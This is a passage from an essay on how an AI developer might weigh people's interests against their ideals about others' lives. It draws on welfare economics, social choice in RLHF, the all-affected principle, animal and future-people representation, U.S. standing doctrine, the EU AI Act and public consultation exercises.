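### Counting other people's gains twice

Many ideals are about how other people's lives should go. Economists have studied these as altruism because they need to know whether to include them when comparing a project's costs and benefits. Suppose two flatmates are considering a shared assistant that is worth 5 units to each of them and costs each of them 6. It isn't worth buying, but they also care about each other.

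| What each flatmate cares about | Score for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own result | −1 | −2 |
| Also half of the other's net result | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | −3 |
| Also half of the other's benefit, ignoring the cost | −1 + 2.5 = +1.5 | +3 |

If each flatmate cares about the other's welfare as a whole, the purchase looks worse than before, and they still don't buy it. If each considers only the benefit to the other and gives it weight *w*, the total becomes −2 + 5*w*. Any weight above 2/5 makes this total positive, so they buy something that leaves both of them worse off.

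In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2006), the economist Theodore Bergstrom shows that an analyst who counts people's pleasure at what others gain must also count their regret at what others pay. If concern for others is spread evenly, the analyst can leave out both. If each of *n* people gives every other person's net result a fraction *a* of the weight she gives her own, counting that concern multiplies the total by 1 + *a*(*n* − 1), which is positive and so can't turn a loss into a gain.

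Uneven concern for other people can change whether the total is positive or negative. If a purchase gives one flatmate 5 units and takes 6 from the other, the total is −1. A friend who cares half as much about the first flatmate as about herself, and not at all about the second, adds 2.5 units, which raises the total to +1.5. The popular hospital patient raised the same problem. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whom Chang quotes, would leave out all concern for other people's welfare to avoid "double or rather multiple counting".

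The same dispute arises over how to value nature. Economists survey people on what they would pay to preserve a place they will never visit, and call that amount the place's existence value. Some economists, including Paul Milgrom in a 1993 paper that Chang cites, argued that cost-benefit analysis should exclude ethical and altruistic values.

Double counting is a good reason to exclude some of these values. A woman may want to save a forest because campers enjoy it. If the analyst has already counted the campers' enjoyment, including her answer counts it twice, and she may not have thought about the loggers who would lose their jobs. But if she wants the forest to survive for its own sake, her answer doesn't include anyone else's welfare, so an analyst who excludes it needs a reason other than double counting.

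Chang also quotes a reply from the environmental economist W. Michael Hanemann that many Catholics ate fish out of a sense of duty before the Second Vatican Council, and no economist suggested excluding them when estimating the demand for fish. Hanemann is right that economists don't normally ask why people want things. But these Catholics were choosing their own food, so the example supports counting ideals about one's own life more clearly than ideals about other people's.

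Some of the ninety objectors may be like the flatmates who ignore the cost. They want to protect the ten users from something they consider harmful, but they haven't thought about the 8 units each user would lose. The company could explain that loss and ask them again. If someone still objects just as strongly, their objection doesn't depend on overlooking the loss, and the economics of altruism gives no reason to discount it.

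### Units and labels

The formula adds interests to ideals, so it needs a common unit for both. Without one, a particular weight has no meaning. If the company rescaled each objection from 2 units to 4, it could halve the weight and get the same totals.

One way to set the unit is to ask people what they would give up for an ideal. If a woman would accept at most 2 units of inconvenience to stop the assistant from answering, her ideal is worth 2 units. "Full weight" then means the weight she gives it herself, and equal budgets of points rely on the same idea. But people's units of welfare still have to be comparable, and some people refuse to make such trades. If one of them says that no amount of convenience could compensate for the wrong, and the company takes this literally, her ideal has infinite value, and halving its weight doesn't change that. She would decide the matter alone at any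 weight above zero unless the company set a maximum.

AI researchers who borrow from welfare economics face a similar difficulty. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) suggest social welfare functions as an ideal standard for judging AI systems. Such a function gives each outcome a single score for society as a whole. They note that it can include moral considerations other than individual utility, but that it is hard to determine how much weight to give them.

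Some decisions don't depend on the weight. Each option's total changes linearly with *w*, so an option that beats another at weights of both 0 and 1 also beats it at every weight in between. When the flatmates care about each other's whole welfare, their purchase scores −2 at one end and −3 at the other, so nobody has to settle the weight to reject it. Answering questions about contraception scores 80 at one end and −100 at the other, so the weight determines whether the AI should answer. For disagreement in general, Korinek and Balwit similarly propose that AI systems follow the rankings on which nearly everyone in a society agrees and leave the rest to political institutions.

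Unequal weights also reward people for mislabelling their claims. At a weight of 1/4, an objector's 2 units count as half a unit. If she says that the answers make her miserable, and the company believes her, her units count in full. When all ninety objectors are honest, their total is 45 and the ten users win with 80. If 24 objectors call their ideals interests, the total rises to (24 × 2) + (66 × 1/2) = 81, and the assistant refuses. At a weight of 0, 41 objectors would have to do this to change the result.

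The less weight ideals receive, the more people gain by presenting a conviction as an interest. A practical advantage of giving ideals full weight, a weight of 1, is that people gain nothing by doing this, although they can still exaggerate how strongly they feel. A discount falls most heavily on honest people, who describe their convictions as convictions.

Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to vote insincerely. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) show how this can happen in RLHF in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it a 6. If she is honest, the average is 5. If she gives it a 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median, or middle rating, is 6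 in both cases, so she has no reason to exaggerate if the developer uses the median.

But using the median wouldn't stop people from mislabelling their claims. Suppose the ten users' ratings each have a weight of 1 and the ninety objectors' ratings each have a weight of 1/10. The users' ratings have a combined weight of 10 and the objectors' have 9, so the weighted median falls among the users' ratings. If two objectors label their ideals as interests, the objectors' combined weight rises to 10.8 and the median falls among their ratings instead. So unequal weights work only if others can check the labels.

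### Social choice in AI training

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect, what to ask and how to combine the answers. To show why the method of combining answers matters, they give an example in which 23 voters rank options A, B and C.

| Method | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place | C |
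| Instant runoff | Drops the option with the fewest first places, then counts again | A |
| Ranked pairs | Compares two options at a time and ignores the narrowest majority if the results form a circle | B |

The voters' rankings are the same each time, and each option wins once. So a developer who had settled on a weight for ideals would still have to choose a method, and that choice could matter as much as the weight.

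One proposal from Conitzer and colleagues is to have a jury rank several answers to the same request and to combine the rankings by an explicit rule before training the model. Another is to train a model to predict how different sorts of people would rate an answer, then combine the predicted ratings for a representative population. Both would make the aggregation rule visible, so that people could argue about it, but neither separates interests from ideals. Their discussion of unequal weights concerns differences between raters, such as experience, not differences between kinds of claim.

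Another proposal could be adapted to separate the two kinds of claim. Each rater would explain her ranking by scoring the answers on several principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to predict the scores for each principle and how to combine them. Conitzer and colleagues have ethical principles in mind, but the list could include "this is useful to me" and "this is right for everyone". The developer would then have estimates of both *I* and *D* and could set *w* openly. Raters who knew the weight could still enter their scores under the wrong principle.

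Stanford's course materials, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, draw on Sen to sort preferences by kind. Their main example is an assistant that helps 5,000 reviewers assess 10,000 papers for a conference. A reviewer who wants to review papers on machine learning has a "non-nosy" preference, while one who thinks junior reviewers should handle the tedious papers has a "nosy" preference. The course recommends respecting preferences by default, but overriding them when they seriously harm others, when people formed them in poor conditions such as fatigue, or when following everyone's preferences would harm the whole community.

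"Nosy" corresponds to what Dworkin called external, so this distinction also cuts across the one between interests and ideals. A senior reviewer may want juniors to take the tedious papers because she thinks it is good training, which is an ideal, or because she doesn't want to read them herself, which is an interest.

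## Who counts as affected

The examples so far stipulated whose claims went into each total. A real company has to decide whose claims to include before it can weigh any of them. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and their best-known answer is the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it.

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian, which required everyone's approval for anything that affected everyone similarly. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970 and quickly saw a problem with it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in American elections because American politics affected them so profoundly.

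In the contraception example, the assistant's policy plainly affects the ten users who want answers. It affects the ninety objectors only if a decision can affect people just by going against their view of what is right. If it can't, the objectors have no say under the principle, which is worse for them than having a low weight.

### Whether an offended ideal is an effect

In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius gives a say to people who are "relevantly" affected, which means that the possible outcomes differ in value for them on some index. Icelanders would get no say over the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they would get one over the teachers' hairspray if it destroyed the ozone layer. Who gets a say depends on what the index includes. An Icelander who is appalled that Texan pupils don't learn about evolution is relevantly affected if the index includes her ideals,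 but not if it measures only health and income.

Arrhenius considers borrowing an index from theories of justice, such as Rawls's primary goods, or from theories of well-being. He warns that well-being may give the wrong answer, because he should have no power over your choice of books or bedroom activities even if it disgusts him so much that his well-being is seriously at stake. This excludes some interest claims as well as ideals. The ninety objectors would get no vote, even though their distress gave them an interest claim.

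The weakness of this approach is that it risks being circular. Arrhenius would build the index by asking which effects are significant enough to deserve a say, so people who use it to decide about the ninety would get back a judgment they had already made on other grounds, probably about privacy. Scanlon's standard of urgency faced the same risk.

Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, first decides which effects count. They are effects on people's essential interests in self-development, meaning the growth of their abilities, and self-determination, meaning control over their own lives and a share in governing with others. Missing a new film because the cinema is full doesn't count. Information about contraception bears directly on control over one's life, so the ten users qualify and the ninety seem not to. An objector could answer that he is governing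 with others when he tries to sustain a community with stricter habits. Warren would reply that nobody's self-determination extends to imposing an essential life choice on someone else. That seems right about contraception, but it doesn't settle the case of a town whose residents disagree about keeping Sundays quiet, because neither side is making an essential life choice for the other.

Other writers count some ideals. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, assume that any reasonable version of the principle needs a moral filter to exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. But they call interests in maintaining biodiversity and housing the poor perfectly valid, and people can want both without gaining anything themselves. Their filter resembles Harsanyi's exclusion of malice and does not exclude benevolent ideals.

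In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015) compares the problem with John Stuart Mill's rule that power may be used against someone only to prevent harm to others. Either principle needs a definition of harm that excludes a fundamentalist's pain at his gay neighbours' relationships without letting officials tell people what is good for them. Warren's index is better at excluding that kind of pain than at limiting officials' judgment, since a pilgrim might call her shrine essential and find that it isn't on the list.

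### If every ideal counts

Goodin, who defended laundering preferences, has argued that nearly everyone is affected by nearly everything, even if only interests count. Suppose a council can fund a project that would change only Ann's life or one that would change only Bob's. If only people whose lives change may vote, nobody knows who may vote until the vote is over. So both should vote, because the decision could affect either. But the council could also have spent the money on other people, so they should vote too. In a passage that Lagerspetz quotes, Goodin concluded that the principle supports giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, again held that in an ideal world democracy could justifiably have no limits on who gets a vote.

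Arrhenius avoids this conclusion by counting only what is at stake between the options being decided on. Suppose one policy gives group X 10 units and takes 10 from group Y, while the other gives X 5 units and does not affect Y. Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy is chosen, and people outside the two groups have nothing at stake. If the effects are uncertain, a person has less influence the less likely the effects are to reach her. This is a good answer for interests, because most decisions do not affect most people's lives.

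Giving people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them doesn't work for ideals. Someone who thinks nobody should eat eggs has a stake in every egg anyone eats, and that stake can't be discounted for uncertainty. He acquired it just by forming an opinion. Arrhenius thinks the people of Copenhagen should have had a say over a Swedish nuclear plant just across the water, because an accident would have reached them. A Dane has to live near the plant to have that stake, but he can disapprove of a Texan textbook from anywhere. If ideals count as effects, the principle includes everyone in every decision and gives the most influence to the people with the strongest opinions about what others do.

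At that point the principle no longer excludes anyone. Lagerspetz adds that it can't guide a compromise either. If a world vote on Waco's curriculum is impractical, the whole United States is not necessarily the next best electorate, because the reasons against a world vote may also apply to a national one.

Goodin thinks including too many people does no harm, because those with no interest at stake will vote at random, their votes will cancel out, and the affected people will decide. Lagerspetz objects that people with nothing at stake often vote on prejudice or on preferences about other people's conduct. He considers a decision that affects 1,000 people but on which another 1,000,000 may vote. If the million lean even slightly one way, splitting 501,000 to 499,000, their majority of 2,000 defeats the affected thousand even if all 1,000 vote the other way.

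There is a case for giving people no influence over decisions that don't affect them. Fung and Gray report that the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein calls this exclusion the "exclusive face" of the principle. Rubenstein applies it to aid organizations and other groups that exist to benefit someone else, and suggests that some of them should not exist in their present form. Applied strictly, it would also deny influence to a woman who campaigns against torture in a foreign prison. Most people would want her to be heard, because the prisoners have a great deal at stake and can't speak for themselves. She is making a claim of ideal, but it is about the prisoners' interests.

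### Votes in proportion to stakes

The principle specifies who should have influence but not how much. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue that each person's power should be proportional to her stake. Angell and Huseby illustrate the appeal of this view with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who favours it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With one vote each, all three proposals fail by 2 to 1. If each person instead gets five votes on the proposal she favours and one on each of the others, all three pass by 5 to 2, and everyone gets what she cares about most.

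In the contraception example, each of the ten users would get eight votes. Each objector would get two votes if ideals create stakes and none if they don't. The result would be 180 to 80 against answering in the first case and 80 to 0 in favour in the second. Proportional voting therefore still requires deciding how much weight ideals should have, because that determines how many votes each objector gets.

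But unlike a weighted total, voting lets ideals affect the result even if they aren't counted when votes are handed out, because a person may cast her votes for any reason. A user who gets eight votes because her health is at stake may use all of them to oppose the assistant's answers on principle.

Supporters of allocating votes in proportion to people's stakes disagree about how to measure a stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would use a theory of social justice and give priority to people who are worse off. Angell and Huseby object that someone the decision barely affects could then outvote someone whose whole life plan depends on it. They also argue that people disagree about justice, and the allocation of votes should not settle that disagreement in advance. They would instead count how many of a person's interests the decision affects, how much it affects them, and how important those interests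 are to the person. Since they accept biodiversity as a valid interest, their measure gives a devoted conservationist more votes than a less committed one, even if neither will ever see the species affected.

Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed giving everyone the same total voting power to spread over the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby replied with an example in which Albert votes in France and Brita votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians and come to have the same stake in Australia's border rules. Since a French vote gives Albert more power over the world than a Swedish vote gives Brita, equal totals would require his vote in Australia to count for less than hers. That seems unfair to Albert, who has just as much to lose there.

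Unequal votes also have a bad history. Lagerspetz recounts that voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between 1 and 100 votes each, depending on how much tax they paid. He adds that such systems were partly justified by the claim that decisions affected wealthier people more. Angell and Huseby answer that a poor community may have more at stake in a site that matters to its way of life than a billionaire has in one of many investments. This is plausible, but someone has to measure both stakes, and Lagerspetz points out that people in politics disagree about that. Warren expects the public to see unequal votes as a denial of equal worth. He would keep votes equal and give the people most affected other ways to be heard, such as parents' associations at schools.

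### Everyone who is subject to the rule

A rival principle gives a vote to everyone who is subject to a decision, meaning everyone bound to obey it. Olympe de Gouges used this argument during the French Revolution, saying that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. A law binds people whatever they think of it, so this test appears to exclude ideals without requiring a theory of welfare.

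However, it is unclear who is subject to a rule. Arrhenius notes that Sweden's seat belt law applies to him even if he never gets into a car, because he could be prosecuted for riding without a belt. But by the same reasoning, South African law applies to everyone on earth, because anyone could be prosecuted for breaking it there. On this reading, the assistant's policy applies to all one hundred people, since any objector who asked about contraception would get the same answer or the same refusal. Each person gets one vote, whatever their reasons, and the ban wins by 90 to 10. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of the all-subjected principle and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

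Lagerspetz thinks citizens are entitled to vote on matters that don't touch their own lives, such as the treatment of conscripts, because their government acts in their name. This gives their ideals standing even when they aren't affected. But the argument lets the ninety say that the assistant answers on their behalf only if a state runs it, not if a company does.

Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, rejects the search for a single rule. She separates the question of who should decide from the questions of how they should decide and what the right decision is. Job candidates have more at stake in an appointment than anyone else, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, Valentini could not vote in the Brexit referendum or the American presidential election. She thinks the American result was the bigger threat to her interests, yet she felt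 more wronged by her exclusion from the referendum, because Britain could easily have included people like her and was changing the terms on which they had moved there.

On Valentini's view, the interests of affected people mostly bear on how to decide, so whoever decides should usually take them into account. The company could likewise consider the objections without giving the ninety a vote. But without a general rule, the company has to judge which values matter in each case, and it will be tempted to choose those that suit it.

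### People who do not exist yet

Some of those who will live with a decision can't take part in it. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, starts from two accounts of why democracy is desirable. On the aggregation model, it is an impartial way of adding up people's interests. On the epistemic model, it is a way of finding the right answer, for the reasons Condorcet gave. The all-affected principle fits the first model. A person's stake is the largest difference that the possible outcomes make to her, and her influence should match it. Future people seem to refute the principle:

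1. Everyone affected by a decision should take part in it.
2. Political decisions affect future people.
3. Future people cannot take part.
4. So the principle is wrong, or at least demands the impossible.

Tännsjö doesn't think that including only the affected people who are available solves the problem. If those with the most at stake are missing, including the rest biases the decision in favour of those included, and it might be better to include none of them. Reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future people isn't enough either, because future people can't hold those representatives to account.

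He rejects premise 2 instead, at least for people who will live several generations from now. He considers three groups.

- Necessary people will exist whatever we decide. Over time there are hardly any of them, because a major policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive. Parfit thought that after three centuries there might be nobody in a community who would have been born under either policy.
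- Actual future people will exist as a result of what we decide. The decision doesn't make them worse off, since without it they would never have lived.
- Merely possible people would have existed if we had decided differently. They never will, so there is nobody to affect.

Suppose we bury nuclear waste carelessly and people in the year 2400 have poorer lives as a result. If their lives are still worth living, Tännsjö says, none of them has reason to wish we had acted otherwise. He still believes this is wrong. But it doesn't wrong anyone in particular, so we can't discover that it is wrong by adding up the interests of the people affected. The present generation has to ask what is morally right, which is a question for the epistemic model.

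Tännsjö also considers the view that we benefit people by creating them. Suppose we must choose between a future with ten billion very happy people and one with eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If each possible person had one vote, the second future would win. If votes were proportional to stakes, and a very happy life were worth 50 units and a barely good one 1 unit, the first would win by 500 billion to 11 billion. But more than 500 billion people with barely good lives would then outvote the ten billion happy ones, which is Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". Tännsjö, a utilitarian, accepts that conclusion but thinks an electorate of imaginary people is too fanciful a way to reach it.

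If he is right, a voter who worries about the year 2400 has an ideal claim, and no interest claims support it. A company or parliament that counted only the interests of affected people would give the distant future no weight. If it also counted ideals, it would give the distant future as much weight as people today happen to give it. The epistemic model avoids both results by treating the voter's concern as a judgment that may be true. But as Arrhenius observes, that model selects voters by competence rather than stakes, which brings back the difficulty of checking anyone's competence on moral questions.

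Premise 2 is also harder to reject than Tännsjö suggests. His argument assumes that a decision affects someone only if she would otherwise have been better or worse off. If the waste gives a woman cancer in 2400, many people would say that we harmed her, even though she owes her existence to the same policy. If they are right, she has an interest claim. Nuclear power also affects people who live near the plants today, so most real decisions belong partly to each model, and somebody has to decide how to combine the two models.

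### Thirty users and the hens

Animals that are alive now are easier to count than distant generations, though they can't take part either. Arrhenius mentions that proxies could represent animals, as they could represent young children. Planetary Democrats (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that nature itself should also have representatives, because political decisions damage it and nobody should need particular mental abilities to be represented. A hen has interest claims because her life can go better or worse for her. Unless a river's existence can also go well or badly for the river, anyone who speaks for it is expressing an ideal or pointing to an impersonal good.

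Suppose an AI shopping agent buys eggs from caged hens by default. This saves each of its 100 users 1 unit compared with barn eggs. Thirty users object for the hens' sake, at 5 units each. The cages harm the hens by 120 units in total. The farm would keep the same hens either way, so Tännsjö's puzzle about who would exist doesn't arise.

| What the company counts | Total for caged eggs | Default |
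|---|---|---|
| Users' savings | 100 | caged |
| Savings and users' ideals | 100 − 150 = −50 | barn |
| Savings and hens' welfare | 100 − 120 = −20 | barn |
| All three | 100 − 150 − 120 = −170 | barn |

In the first row, the company excludes ideals to stop people from interfering in one another's lives. This also leaves out the hens' interests, because only the objectors' ideals represented them. The second row protects the hens, but only because enough users care. With five objectors instead of thirty, their ideals would total 25 units and the hens would be caged, although they would suffer just as much. The objections also need not grow if the farm has ten times as many hens. People's ideals are therefore a poor substitute for the interests of the animals they care about, especially if the animals are unpopular.

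The third row gives the same result without any ideals, so a company that counts hens directly can exclude ideals and still protect them. The last row may count one concern twice. This doesn't change the decision here, but it would if the cages reduced the hens' welfare by only 60 units. The savings and the hens' welfare would then total +40, in favour of caged eggs, and adding the objections would bring the total to −110, against them.

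To measure the double counting, the company could ask the thirty whether they would still object if it had given the hens' loss full weight and the savings had turned out to be greater. Suppose twenty say they wouldn't. They wanted the hens' suffering taken into account, and the company has done so. The other ten think it wrong to keep an animal in a cage for cheaper food, however small its loss. Their objection, worth 50 units, isn't already counted in the hens' loss. With the hens' loss at 60, the total is 100 − 60 − 50 = −10 if ideals count in full, so the agent buys barn eggs. If ideals count at half weight, the total is +15 and the agent buys caged eggs. Counting the hens therefore removes most of the reason for counting the users' ideals, but the company still has to decide how much weight to give the ten users' objection.

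### Every sentient being

The philosopher Adrià Moret has made a similar proposal for future AI systems far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested aligning such a system with what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Moret would extend this to what every sentient being would want under those conditions, including animals and any digital minds that can feel.

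1. A system that followed only men's considered wishes would take women's interests into account only as far as men cared about them.
2. That would be unacceptable, even if men might turn out to care a great deal.
3. A system that follows only human wishes takes animals and digital minds into account only as far as humans care about them.
4. So that is unacceptable too, for the same reason.

Relying on the thirty objectors to protect the hens' interests has the defect described in step 3. Moret thinks the danger is greater for animals than for excluded humans, because factory farming shows how little people have cared about animals so far. Digital minds may be in even more danger, since someone could copy them cheaply in vast numbers.

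Yudkowsky objects that animals' minds are so unlike ours that including them might have results we would hate. He also thinks that programmers who included them would be siding with people who care about animals against people who don't. Moret replies that nobody would leave out infants, or adults who have never heard of AI, just because others had the power to do so. This is a good reply to the charge of taking sides, since leaving animals out takes a side too. Moret answers the worry that foxes would vote for killing by saying that their prey would want even more strongly not to suffer.

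It is harder to say what a hen would want if she knew more and had thought for longer. A hen that could reflect on her values would have little in common with the one in the cage. Moret admits that we have no idea what a squirrel's considered wishes would be, but points out that people can't work out their own either. Still, we can estimate what a cage does to a hen's welfare without knowing her considered wishes. The proposal could also lead to double counting, as in the egg example, because many humans' considered wishes would include concern for animals whose own wishes the system was already counting.

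Digital minds also make it hard to decide who counts. Moret would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a program, each with a 1 per cent chance of being sentient and 1 unit to lose if it is. The expected loss is 10,000 units, far more than the hundred shoppers and the hens have at stake together. An AI system could also create huge numbers of easily pleased minds in order to satisfy them. To prevent this, Moret would have the system count only the beings that exist at the time, so that they decide which new minds are created. But this rule wouldn't stop a company from making its copies before the counting began. It would also leave minds that don't yet exist entirely dependent on how much existing ones care about them.

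Moret doesn't conclude that developers should definitely attempt this. A system that recognized digital minds but misjudged their suffering might create enormous numbers of miserable ones, and a campaign to include animals might provoke a backlash that left them worse off.

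## How AI governance treats the two kinds of claim

Judges and legislators have to decide who may bring a lawsuit, comment on a permit or demand an explanation, even though philosophers don't agree on who counts as affected by a decision. Their rules often separate interests from ideals without using either word, and some of those rules now cover AI.

### Who may sue

U.S. federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has standing, meaning a personal stake in the outcome. In the Supreme Court case *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Sierra Club tried to stop officials from approving a Disney ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California. It relied on a statute that allows people "adversely affected or aggrieved" by a federal agency's action to challenge that action. The club argued that its long record of protecting nature made it a suitable representative of the public, and did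 not claim that its members used the valley.

The Court rejected this argument by four votes to three. The majority accepted that spoiling a landscape can injure people as much as losing money can, even if many people share the injury. But it held that whoever sues must be among the injured, and that an "interest in a problem" is not enough, however longstanding. The majority saw no objective way to let the Sierra Club sue because it cared while turning away a smaller group, or any citizen, who cared as much.

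So a hiker who would lose her favourite walk could sue, but a woman who wanted the valley left wild and would never go there could not. Once in court, the injured person could also argue for the public interest. Other groups told the justices that the Sierra Club ran camping trips to Mineral King, and the majority left the club free to ask the trial court for permission to amend its complaint. With an amended complaint, the club could therefore have relied on one camper's injury to argue for the ideals of its 78,000 members.

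The U.S. Supreme Court's *Diamond v. Charles* (1986) is closer to the contraception example. Lower courts had blocked parts of an Illinois abortion law, and the state did not appeal. Eugene Diamond, a paediatrician with a conscientious objection to abortion, tried to defend the law in the state's place, but the Court ruled that he lacked standing. He argued that more births would bring him more patients, which the Court found speculative, and that doctors have a stake in medical standards, which it treated as a wish to see the law obeyed. He also argued that he had a daughter, but he had not shown that she was still a minor or otherwise unable to assert her own rights. Doctors who performed abortions did have standing, because they risked prosecution. The Court reasoned that a ruling can profoundly affect people's lives and liberty, so the people with a direct stake should decide whether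 to seek one.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously applied the same rule in 2024 in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the Food and Drug Administration for making the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. They neither prescribed nor took the drug, so their position was much like that of the ninety objectors. The Court held that a moral objection to what other people do, however strong, does not give anyone standing to sue, and that people can pursue such objections through politics. It agreed that a doctor would suffer a concrete injury if the government made her give treatment against her conscience. But these doctors could not show that this would happen to them, because federal law lets them refuse.

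The courts therefore protect a person's ideals about her own conduct, such as a doctor's refusal to take part in an abortion, but not her ideals about other people's conduct. This is not quite the same as separating interests from ideals. It seems a better filter than excluding all ideals or all external preferences, since it protects the ten users from the ninety without ignoring a believer's claim to live by his own faith.

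If an agency breaks the law without injuring anyone in the required way, the filter may leave nobody able to sue, and the justices said in 2024 that this is no reason to let someone in. Judges can also move a claim across the line by describing it differently. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court ruled 7 to 2 in January 2026 that Michael Bost, a congressman, could bring a case about an election. The majority opinion relied on a candidate's inherent interest in "the integrity of the election", though two of the seven justices disagreed with that reasoning. A candidate has more at stake in an election than other citizens do, but an interest in its integrity sounds much like an ideal that any citizen could hold.

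### Rules that admit a cause

European environmental law is more open to claims of ideal. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on the public's rights in environmental decisions, requires public authorities to give environmental information to anyone who asks, even if they state no interest. It reserves some rights to take part in decisions for "the public concerned", meaning people who are affected by a decision or have an interest in it. Organizations that promote environmental protection automatically count as having an interest if they meet the requirements of national law.

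Under a rule like this, the Sierra Club could have sued without finding a member who camped on the land. The drafters told governments to treat such an organization as if it had an interest, partly for the sake of future generations, who can't take part themselves. They did not claim that the organization itself suffers when a forest is felled. The rule covers only groups that promote environmental protection, so a group that campaigned for more ski resorts would have to establish its interest some other way. The countries that joined the treaty had therefore already decided which ideal deserved help.

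An individual with the same convictions can enforce fewer rights. In a study of the Convention's provisions on going to court, Jerzy Jendrośka concludes that one of the main ones lets environmental organizations enforce rights of participation, while an individual can use it only to defend rights to her own "private" environment. The practical case for this arrangement is that an organization has to exist, recruit members and satisfy the state's conditions, so a passing opinion isn't enough to bring a case. But these requirements test how well people have organized around a conviction, which is a poor guide to how many people hold it and doesn't show whether it is right.

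The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a rule for each kind of claim. Under Article 85, any person or organization with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, even if the infringement did not affect them. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only to a person who is subject to a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

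Suppose a firm uses such a system to reject a job applicant. She can ask the firm to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A man who has never applied there but thinks it degrading for software to judge people can't ask for that explanation. He can complain to the authority that the firm broke the Act, and the authority must take his complaint into account in its supervision, but it doesn't have to give him the result he wants.

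This division is sensible because the two rights serve different purposes. An explanation helps someone contest a decision about her own life, and giving it to strangers could expose her private affairs. Complaints help an authority discover violations, which a stranger may notice as easily as a victim. The man's conviction gives him a motive to report, but the authority acts on the violation. So the Act lets people complain because of their ideals without giving those ideals any weight. If the ninety complained that contraception is wrong, they would have to identify a provision that the assistant's answers infringed.

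### What developers ask the public

Laws of this kind leave most of an assistant's behaviour to the company that makes it, and some companies have asked the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, which asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes the method: participants proposed principles and then voted on some of the proposals. This format invites people to state ideals, since a man who wants clearer answers about his own medicines has to present this as a principle for everybody's chatbot, and others vote on it as one.

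In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how it intends the models to behave. Such a comparison shows a developer where the public disagrees with its policy, but the disagreement may come from interests or ideals, depending on how people understood the question.

Bell and colleagues combine annotators' reasons for preferring one answer to another with PRISM, a survey in which people described the principles that AI should follow whatever it was doing. The annotators' reasons were mostly about whether answers were direct, correct and helpful. Tone, fairness and safety came up far more often in the survey. The researchers explain that people rarely think to ask for something a model already does well, and that dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use.

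This contrast only loosely matches the one between interests and ideals. Privacy is a general principle in the survey, but most people also want it for themselves. Conversely, one annotator compared two replies to a message in nonsense words and preferred the one that asked what the words meant, because the other asked the user to rephrase "in English" and seemed dismissive. The annotator didn't need help with the message and was defending a view of how an assistant ought to treat people.

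To turn thousands of comments into a short list of principles, the researchers used a language model to rewrite each comment as one or more general rules. One survey participant wrote "Do not show me any vile or unethical responses," which the model rewrote as a rule that AI should not provide vile or unethical responses. The participant's request concerned their own screen and could have been met by an account setting, but the rewritten rule covers what anybody may see. A developer who counted the rewritten rules would find more support for restricting other people than the participants had expressed.

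The method also treats small groups unevenly. The researchers grouped the survey principles to keep different sets of values represented, with each group standing for at least three contributions. They then ranked the principles by closeness to the centre of all the statements, a rough substitute for consensus, and kept the highest-ranked ones. An unusual principle could therefore survive the grouping but be dropped after the ranking.

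The researchers asked participants to compare the finished constitution with one inferred from preferences alone, both for their own use and for governing AI widely. Many exercises don't ask both questions. Participants preferred the finished constitution for both purposes, so nobody had to decide which answer mattered more. The harder cases are those where the two answers conflict, as with the driverless car that people thought was right for everyone but didn't want to ride in.

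### Which reasons for asking extend to ideals

Companies seldom explain why public opinion should bind them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines three reasons for letting the people affected by an AI, rather than experts in ethics, choose its constraints.

One argument is that people know best what is good for them, so an AI will serve them better if they decide how it behaves. This is a reason to consult people about their own interests. It supports asking the ten users what they need to know about contraception, but not asking the ninety, who are unlikely to know better than the ten what is good for the ten. Steingrüber and Baum add that the argument's defenders must address cases where people seem to vote against their own interests, and must compare the public with good experts, not with a caricature of them.

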